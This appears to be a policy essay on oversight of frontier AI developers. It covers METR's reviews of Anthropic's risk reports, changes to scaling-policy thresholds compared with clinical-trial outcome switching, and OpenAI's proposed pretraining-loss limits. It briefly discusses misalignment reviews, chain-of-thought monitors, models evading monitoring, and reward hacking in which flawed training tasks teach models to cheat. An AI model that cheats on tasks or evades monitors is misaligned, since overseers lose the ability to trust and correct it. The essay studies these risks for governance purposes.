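The first review came out on October 20 and covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, itself one of the models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes,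 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report, and the reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or blacked out any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

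METR saw far more for its review of the automated-research section, published on November 5. It received a private version of the report and extensive internal data on training runs, computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. It also interviewed staff and carried out its own investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two conclusions are compatible, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

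The investigation put a number on the speed-up. Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR thought that AI doing research accounted for most of the difference. The uncertainty was wide, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

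Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the best estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, with a range extending well to either side. The comparison is also imperfect because METR's number is for October, not July, and concerns progress on well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to aggregate capabilities. The evidence supports calling a crossing "plausible", but not much more. However, under the precautionary rule that developers apply to biological weapons, a company that cannot rule out a crossing should act as if it had happened.

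The deeper access affected the answer. Including unreleased models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace, but the unreleased models remove most of the support for that view. The earlier, lightweight kind of review might well have missed this.

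### What followed from the disagreement

Anthropic came to agree with METR fairly quickly. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. On December 4 the head of its UK office wrote to a committee of the British Parliament that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions (White, 2026). METR may have persuaded Anthropic, or both may have been looking at the same internal trend. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold requires a delay only in some situations that depend on competitors, such as when Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model.

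If Anthropic had accepted in August that its models were over the threshold, the security, logging and reporting commitments would have applied almost three months sooner. External review would also have become compulsory for any significantly redacted report on those models. Under the conclusion Anthropic reached in August, that review was optional.

Other people could not check METR's finding. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its power to redact, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

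Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version on November 27. Anthropic refused, and White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne replied the same day that commercial secrecy may justify not publishing the evidence, but does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee that promises confidentiality. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026). His distinction is reasonable, and since Anthropic had already let an outside organisation read the material in confidence, it would have to explain why elected representatives could not do the same.

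Another MP, David Reed, asked the British government on November 30 about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Neither his question nor the government's reply, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), gives a reason for the pause or connects it to METR's work.

### The two systems compared

| | Drug-trial committee | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the results first | The committee; the sponsor normally sees no comparison between the arms | Anthropic, which runs most of the tests |
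| Access to raw data | Complete, through an independent statistician | Only the internal report for the October review; extensive internal data for November |
| Timing | Before the decision to continue or stop | Months after the models covered by the report were in use |
| Payment | The sponsor pays the members | None, but the company supplies access |
| Right to publish | Usually none during the trial | Yes, subject to redactions; Anthropic had a veto over the October review |
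| Power to stop | None, but regulators can halt the trial | None |

METR does better than a typical trial committee in two respects. It takes no money for its risk assessments, although its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. It also publishes its opinion under its own name, while most trial committees can only write to the sponsor.

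Its main disadvantage is timing. A trial committee reviews the data before the next patients receive the drug, but METR published its conclusions about the July 15 models on November 5, after it had worked with Anthropic on evaluations of two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. By then its opinion could affect only later decisions.

A developer could not fully copy the secrecy of a drug trial, because its engineers need to know what a model can do in order to build safeguards, and anyone with access to the model can test it. But an outside evaluator could keep its own tasks private, run the decisive test on them, and send the result to the developer and the reviewers at the same time. That would prevent the developer from training its model on those tasks, or from running the test repeatedly and reporting only the best score.

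### Are there enough independent reviewers?

Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot check Anthropic at all, because it has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

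METR has published findings that a reviewer under Anthropic's control would be reluctant to write. It told the company in May that its evidence was inadequate, and in November that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold. Friendships could still influence what reviewers look for, or how long they give the company the benefit of the doubt. Anthropic's rules exclude relatives, partners and housemates but not friends, and in a small field a ban on friendship would probably leave nobody qualified. Trial sponsors handle some lesser conflicts by disclosing them and appointing other members who don't share them. A panel drawn from METR, a government institute and a university would be harder to influence than six people from one organisation.

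The shortage of reviewers is harder to fix. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord published a risk report every four months, reviewers would have to complete 18 reviews a year, or about one every three weeks. Anthropic's August report alone ran to 186 pages. METR is also taking part in OpenAI's pilot for embedded evaluators. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Repeatable tests would help with the shortage because less experienced people could run them, leaving the experts to debate what the results mean.

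Reviewers' dependence on access worries me less than it would if they were paid per review, but this dependence is still the weakest part of the system.

A developer that dislikes a review can choose not to invite the reviewer back. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to AISI for testing. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, but in both cases Anthropic decided whether the testing would happen.

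Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors don't need the bank's permission to stay, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change what it does. METR has neither advantage. A contract that guaranteed access for several years and that only the trust could end would make METR less dependent on the company's permission, but giving METR the power to order changes would require a law.

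### Secrecy and delay

Developers have secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with deeper access could leak a method for getting around safeguards, work out details of a model's design from its outputs, or carry knowledge from one company to the next. They think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where reviewers can read documents but not remove them. Supervising visitors also takes time from the company's security staff, who may be scarce.

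These measures protect the company's secrets while the reviewer is working, but they don't help the public judge a conclusion whose evidence they can't see. It would help if a second independent reader, such as AISI or a parliamentary committee, read the same unredacted material and reported whether it supported METR's conclusion. The public would then no longer have to rely on METR's account alone.

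The developer's most practical objection is delay. A 30-day review before every release would delay each one by a month, while rivals launch new models every few weeks. But reviewers can do most of the work before the final model is ready. Those who already work inside the company can study the training process, agree on the tests and read the draft safety case during training. METR needed ten business days for its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1, and a team that knew the company well could probably do a narrower check in less time.

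The developer could then send the decisive results to the reviewers and its executives at the same time, and give the reviewers perhaps a week to recommend release, further testing or a halt. The executives would still decide, as a drug's sponsor does. If they rejected the recommendation, they would have to publish it with their reasons before release, and the reviewers would be free to respond. A full review of the risk report could follow within the 30 days that Anthropic's policy already allows.

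## Should a criterion be open to change once results arrive?

Executives who reject their reviewers' advice have to explain why. Changing the criterion can be easier than rejecting the advice, because a model that crossed the old threshold may fall below the new one. But some criteria turn out to be wrong, and developers need to be able to correct them. Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, and Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023.

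### How trial outcomes change without notice

A trial's outcomes are what researchers measure to judge a treatment, such as deaths or blood pressure. Researchers are supposed to name the primary ones, usually one or two, in advance.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether researchers kept to the outcomes they had named in advance. They compared each trial's paper with a protocol or registry entry dated before the trial began, covering all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change.

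Even so, 58 of the 67 papers had undeclared discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, none of them in the *New England Journal of Medicine* or *JAMA*. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes. The *New England Journal* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. This comparison had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

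The study does not show why the outcomes changed or how many conclusions were wrong as a result. An earlier review cited by Goldacre and colleagues found eight studies on how switching outcomes affected statistical significance. In half of the trials, the switch favored significant results. The plans were public in all these cases, but that did little good when editors didn't compare them with the papers.

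### Did registration reduce the number of positive results?

Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

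Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If investigators could have chosen the main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the trials could have looked positive, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. New drugs would have looked worse if more of the later trials had compared them with effective treatments, but the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after). Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which would tend to produce more positive results, not fewer.

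Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. No trial from before 2000 was registered and every later one was, so the effect of registration can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around then. Kaplan and Irvin therefore don't claim that registration caused the fall.

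Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so their investigators must have registered them partway through. Registering midway can still prevent a biased choice of outcome, as long as the investigators don't yet know which arm is ahead.

### How researchers can change a plan fairly

In the invented heart trial, suppose the sponsor expected 200 deaths in the first year, but the open report shows only 120 across both arms. The sponsor might amend the protocol to follow patients for longer, or to count heart attacks as well as deaths. The combined total doesn't show which arm had fewer deaths, so the sponsor can't use it to pick the change that favors the drug.

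When researchers amend a clinical trial's protocol, they date the change and give a reason, and an ethics board reviews it. CONSORT requires them to declare any changed outcomes in the final paper. Goldacre and colleagues followed this rule in their own study when they added two outcomes at the end and labelled them as unplanned.

American drug regulations also distinguish between protocol changes by urgency. A sponsor that discovers an immediate hazard to patients can change the protocol at once and notify the authorities afterwards. For most other changes, it must first get the ethics board's approval.

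An AI developer's evaluation has no second arm, so anyone who sees a model's score knows which changes to the criterion would help the model pass. But the developer can hide the results from the people who repair the test. In the invented case of the 40 simulated networks, the model took 13, and staff who knew the score found configuration errors in two of the 13. Leaving out those two gives 11 of 38, or 29%, just under the original limit of 30%.

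An engineer who hadn't seen the results would have to check all 40 networks, including the 27 that the model failed to take. Suppose the engineer finds the same two errors, plus three networks that a setup mistake had made impossible to break into. Removing all five leaves 11 of 35, or 31%, and training stops.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) described the first version of its policy as a public commitment that would "evolve over time". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, highlighted the company's promise to pause training larger models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not keep up with the matching safety procedures.

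The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, that it at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and press the American government to act.

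By May 2025, Anthropic had worked out the details of a pause. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it would monitor a new model's capabilities during pretraining. If they matched those of a model that needed stricter security than the company had, it would pause training until that security was in place. If temporary measures could not protect an existing model, Anthropic would withdraw it from use or delete its weights.

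The same version also made the security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to get around the model's filters than to steal the model. The argument is sensible, but the change took effect on May 14, about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

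Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24 without the general promise to pause. Anthropic's main reasons were that it risked falling behind less careful rivals, had found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and might be unable to meet the highest safety standards alone. For example, a report by the research organisation RAND had described meeting its strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

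Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. But it added that confidently ruling out that a model had reached this threshold was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It also knew that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly.

Anthropic already had the security that the lower research threshold required, so it was not escaping a pause that a test result had triggered. But it gave up the promise as it became harder to show that its models were below a threshold, and such a promise begins to matter at that point.

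### Four definitions of automated research

Anthropic has defined its thresholds for automated research in four ways since March 2025:

| Version | What would cross the threshold | Anthropic's stated reason | What it already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Lower: doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Upper: two years of progress in one, at the 2018–2024 rate | To clarify when it would need stronger safeguards | Its models were below both |
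| February 2026 | The upper threshold only | Preset levels had proved ambiguous | The lower threshold was becoming hard to rule out |
| April 2026 | Replacing all research staff at a competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress expected without AI's help | Readers had found "doubling" unclear | The findings of its February risk report |
| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be double the fastest earlier rate | Steady progress should not count as runaway acceleration | METR had criticised its evidence in May |

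In the calculation behind the original upper threshold, Anthropic estimated that computing power for training had grown 4.2 times a year, that better algorithms were worth a further 2.8 times, and that improvements after pretraining were worth 3 times. Together these multiply to about 35 times a year, so two years of progress in one year would be 35², or roughly 1,000 times. The last of the three factors was an informal estimate, and if it had been 2 instead of 3, the threshold would have been about 550 times.

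Dropping the lower research threshold in February removed little immediate protection. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing harmful goals. The company had just published a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its new risk reports cover some of the same ground. But the old policy required Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. Without the change, Anthropic might soon have had to treat a model as over the lower research threshold.

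The April wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), made one part of the threshold easier to reach by adding the replacement of research staff as a separate way to meet it. Anthropic said on its website that this and another clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance, although it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in its changelog.

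In July, by contrast, Anthropic made the other route harder. Suppose that models would improve fourfold a year without AI's help, and that the fastest earlier rate was ninefold. The April wording would have counted 16-fold progress in a year (4 × 4) as a doubling, but the July wording also requires progress to reach 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic must also now find it likely, not just possible, that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

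The change fits the threshold's purpose of detecting when AI research keeps speeding itself up. However, it took effect on July 8, a week before the assessment date for the August risk report, in which Anthropic judged itself to be below the threshold. METR had already challenged the company's evidence on this subject, so Anthropic knew that the judgement was contested when it changed the test. The timing doesn't prove a bad motive, and in November the company told investors that it had met even the stricter definition.

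### Novel biological weapons

Anthropic also changed its higher threshold for biological weapons twice in 2026. The 2025 version covered models that could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. The February 2026 version covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. It applied only to weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19.

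In May, Anthropic changed the test from whether a model can help a team to whether it can substitute for the scarce experts the team would otherwise have to recruit. This loosened the threshold, because substituting for experts is harder for a model. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, also tightens the threshold by requiring less damage than before, now only an amount comparable to that of Covid-19.

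Anthropic's stated reason was "to better track the threat model of concern". The changelog mentions no test results. Three months later, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August risk report found that Anthropic's models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold.

Under the February wording, significant help could have met the criterion if the weapons were destructive enough. To judge the revision, an outsider would need to know whether Anthropic already had this evidence in May and how it would have rated the same models under the old wording.

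### The case for judgement

Anthropic mainly argues that nobody yet knows which test result would prove a model dangerous. Its models do so well on quick biology tests that it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials are too slow to settle the question. If Anthropic had committed in 2023 to halt at a set score on a quick test, it might by now have had to halt over a result that provides little evidence about real weapons.

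Some early thresholds also turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and operate independently. In 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level originally specified, did not justify those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. It also found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests, and it came to regard fixed lists of safeguards for later capability levels as "overly rigid".

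The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a similar argument when they told Goldacre and colleagues that planned outcomes and methods can prove "suboptimal or wrong" and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship".

When the number is published, a developer that knows the dangerous tasks can also train its model to fail them. In the network case, the developer might remove everything resembling the 40 networks from the training data. The model could then score below 12 and still be able to attack other networks. An expert free to try new tasks might notice this, but evaluators following a rule tied to the original 40 would clear the model.

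Strict rules can make a developer less honest about its results. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold, when the announcement did not oblige it to stop anything. This lends the argument some support, because Anthropic might have been slower to announce it if it had first needed security against theft by states, as the 2025 policy required at the upper research threshold.

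### The case for binding rules

These arguments show why a criterion may be hard to write, but they don't justify letting the developer decide the doubtful cases. When the evidence can support either conclusion, the executives with the most to lose from stopping can choose the one they want.

The 2025 policy included a precautionary default for ambiguous cases, which Anthropic applied to Opus 4. Under the current policy, the company counts the automated-research threshold as met only if it determines that one of the two routes applies. This shifts the burden of proof from showing that a model is below the threshold to showing that it is above it.

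The shift matters most for evidence like METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which was close to a doubling but very uncertain. A company that had to rule out a doubling could not do so with that estimate, while one that had to establish a doubling could reasonably say it was not yet sure. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to specify a default in advance rather than leave the decision open.

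A public promise to pause also makes it more embarrassing to continue. Williams and Freund argue that releasing a model in breach of such a promise would have drawn much more scrutiny than releasing it with a risk report that admits the danger. They are less worried than others about losing the promise because they doubt Anthropic would have kept it. On balance, they prefer an honest policy with more disclosure, but note that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

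Some objections to fixed rules have practical answers. Outside evaluators can keep their tasks private so that a developer can't train to the test, and engineers who haven't seen the results can repair faulty tasks. The developer's incentive to hide that a model has crossed a threshold is a more serious problem. It is a reason to let outsiders do the decisive measurement, because removing the consequences of a crossing would make the developer's announcement more honest but less useful.

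A developer therefore needs a way to replace a bad criterion, but should not be able to loosen one for a model whose results it has already seen.

### How to allow changes

Several arrangements could limit a developer's freedom to rewrite its criteria without freezing them. Some already exist in part:

| Arrangement | Where it exists |
|---|---|
| Public log of changes | Anthropic publishes one; trial registries keep dated versions |
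| Waiting period before a change takes effect | Not in Anthropic's policy |
| Outside approval of loosening | Ethics boards review changes to trials; Anthropic consults its trust, but the board decides |
| Freedom to tighten, with delays for loosening | Drug trials have a version for urgent safety changes; Anthropic has a few related promises |

Anthropic's log is fairly good. It gives reasons for most changes, and the company also publishes marked-up copies of many new versions. But the biology revision shows that, for each change to a threshold, the log should also list the relevant results the company already had and any existing model whose rating would be different. Somebody outside the company should check each entry, since the *COMPare* results show that a public record achieves little by itself.

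Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect, and California's disclosure rule also allows a developer to publish a change after making it. Requiring 90 days between publishing a change and applying it would give critics time to object, and would stop a developer from changing a criterion to clear a model that had failed a test the week before. The wait would also delay good corrections, so it should apply only to changes that loosen a criterion.

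Loosening a criterion could require approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, since it already approves Anthropic's choice of external reviewers. The trust would need technical advice and access to the unredacted results. It is part of Anthropic's own governance, so it would be a weaker check than a regulator, but executives who propose a change would still need agreement from people who don't run the business.

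Anthropic has accepted that rules should be easier to tighten than to loosen, though not for its thresholds. It promises to keep its existing weapons safeguards at least as robust over time, and says it will try not to make its safety goals less ambitious simply because it failed to meet them. No outside party judges whether it keeps these promises. The Next Web reported that the company had loosened biology safeguards on a public model this year, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether its overall protection was still as robust.

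The developer would also need to define loosening. It could apply the old and new wording to the results of all its past models and to a range of hypothetical results. If any result crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the change would count as loosening, even if it tightened the threshold for others. By this test, Anthropic would have had to delay its May revision on biological weapons and its July revision on automated research.

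During the wait, the developer would judge its models under both versions of the criterion, publish both conclusions, and act on the stricter one. METR did something similar in May, when it expected Anthropic to revise a risk report that METR had just reviewed. It published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that readers use the original.

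## Should developers share one limit, and what should it measure?

A developer that stops because of a strict criterion can lose customers and staff to a rival that has none. If the rival is also less careful, stopping may do little for safety, because the rival will soon build a similar model. This is a collective-action problem, because the companies might all be better off if they all stopped, but each has a reason to carry on.

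In an invented case, two developers each choose whether to halt or continue. Each one that continues adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost each developer $200 billion, so its choice costs each of them an expected $2 billion. If both halt, each loses $1 billion through the delay. If only one halts, it loses $5 billion in business and the other gains $3 billion. The table shows the first developer's expected result.

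| | Rival halts | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer halts | −$1 billion | −$7 billion |
| Developer continues | +$1 billion | −$4 billion |

Each developer does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. So both continue and each loses $4 billion, when each would have lost $1 billion if both had halted.

But if the catastrophe would cost each company $800 billion, a developer whose rival continues loses $13 billion by halting and $16 billion by continuing, so it should still halt. A company that says competition forces it to continue is therefore also making a claim about how large the danger is. The table also counts only the company's own losses, while most of the harm would fall on other people.

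Developers accept short delays on their own. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Neither delay shows what a company would do if it had to stop for a year.

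### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy instead commits the company to a delay in cases such as when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model.

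A reasonable argument for both clauses is that withholding a model protects few people once its dangerous ability is available elsewhere. The counterargument is that the clauses let every developer wait for the others to stop first, especially when the race is close. If three developers have nearly equal models and each promises to stop only when it is clearly ahead, none of them has to stop, even if all three models are dangerous.

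OpenAI's clause could also loosen standards in steps. One careless release allows a second company to relax its rules, and that company's release gives a third the same excuse. The promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this down but ties the standard to the least careful developer. Outsiders can at least see when a rival has released a model, whereas Anthropic's clause depends on what rivals have not yet released, and clear evidence about that is rare.

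A shared limit would remove the need to guess, provided the companies could agree on something to measure.

### How pretraining loss works

One candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both.

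Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Evaluators give the model the first part of the sentence and look up the probability it assigned to the next token (a word or piece of a word). They do this for each token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. If a model gave 50% to "really", 90% to "like" and 20% to "chocolate", its loss would be

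(0.69 + 0.11 + 1.61) / 3 = 0.80

Its perplexity would be e^0.80, or about 2.2, so its average uncertainty would equal that of a choice among about 2.2 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40%, and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a typical probability of about 50%.

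OpenAI's models may reach a loss of 0.70 soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits a trend to OpenAI's published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate and almost three years at the older one.

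The faster trend is based on only a few models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small. The post also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

### What OpenAI proposes

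Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a "concrete milestone". His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out. He also wants shared norms for evaluating models in the new range and for testing their safety cases by the time anyone first uses them.

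The best argument for using loss is that developers don't have to guess which danger will come next. Pachocki writes that he does not know what abilities will appear between losses of 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them. A limit on loss would apply to any ability that came from better pretraining, including unexpected ones that a capability threshold for hacking would miss.

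*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well on the tasks tested, and that some abilities appeared only once loss fell below a certain level. But those models shared the same training text, tokenizer and basic design, which rival companies' models do not.

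Loss also doesn't predict which ability will appear. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss. A developer whose model was near a loss of 0.70 would know to expect something new, but not whether to prepare for a model that was better at proofs or at cyberattacks.

On November 30, Altman and Brockman put the idea in more general terms in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. The limits could rise over time, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a comment on the proposal, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, because each limit would hold until it was raised,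 but the criticism is close to right if the developer alone decides when its safeguards are sufficient.

### Why two companies' losses are hard to compare

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. He also noted that each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the curves' shapes but not their heights.

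The researcher David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, had already pointed out a problem with measuring loss per token. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a file of code, with a total loss of 800. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67, and the second model seems to have passed through the whole range that worries Pachocki.

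Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, and OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that an adjustment would not be hard. The private test code is a bigger obstacle. The companies would need a common set of new, unpublished text, which an outside party would have to write and keep secret.

### Progress that loss does not measure

The first of Kaplan's three drawbacks is that loss measures only pretraining and misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. To show this, he compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is. It can therefore compare models that took different tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the results for four OpenAI models:

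| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

A limit on loss alone would also have missed most of what changed in AI from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The loss of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years between the two. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that scores on its index began rising faster in 2024, at about the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

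Even within pretraining, a lower loss does not always mean a more accurate model, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose one model always ranks the correct token first but gives it a probability of 51%, while another gives the correct token 99% nine times out of ten and 1% otherwise. The first has a loss of 0.67 and the second 0.47, so the less accurate model has the lower loss.

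### How developers could get around a limit on loss

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for instance by leaving some kinds of code out of pretraining and teaching them later. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection in a comment on Manheim's post. Manheim thought pretraining loss was harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agreed that a developer could easily spoil its score on purpose.

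A company could also obey the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. If a training task has a flaw that lets a model score well by cheating, the training teaches the model to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of training tasks and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

This is a serious objection to a limit on pretraining alone, but such a limit could still be useful if developers combined it with one on reinforcement learning. Pachocki also proposed using measurements besides perplexity, although he did not specify them.

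A pause at the limit would also leave researchers free to look for better training methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays this concern from Anthropic, and Stein-Perlman shares it. If researchers doubled the efficiency of training during a six-month pause, the next run would achieve as much as a run twice its size would have before the pause. The pause would have delayed the danger without leaving much more time to respond once training restarted.

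### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan proposes tracking three things as well as loss:

- the model's overall ability after all its training
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

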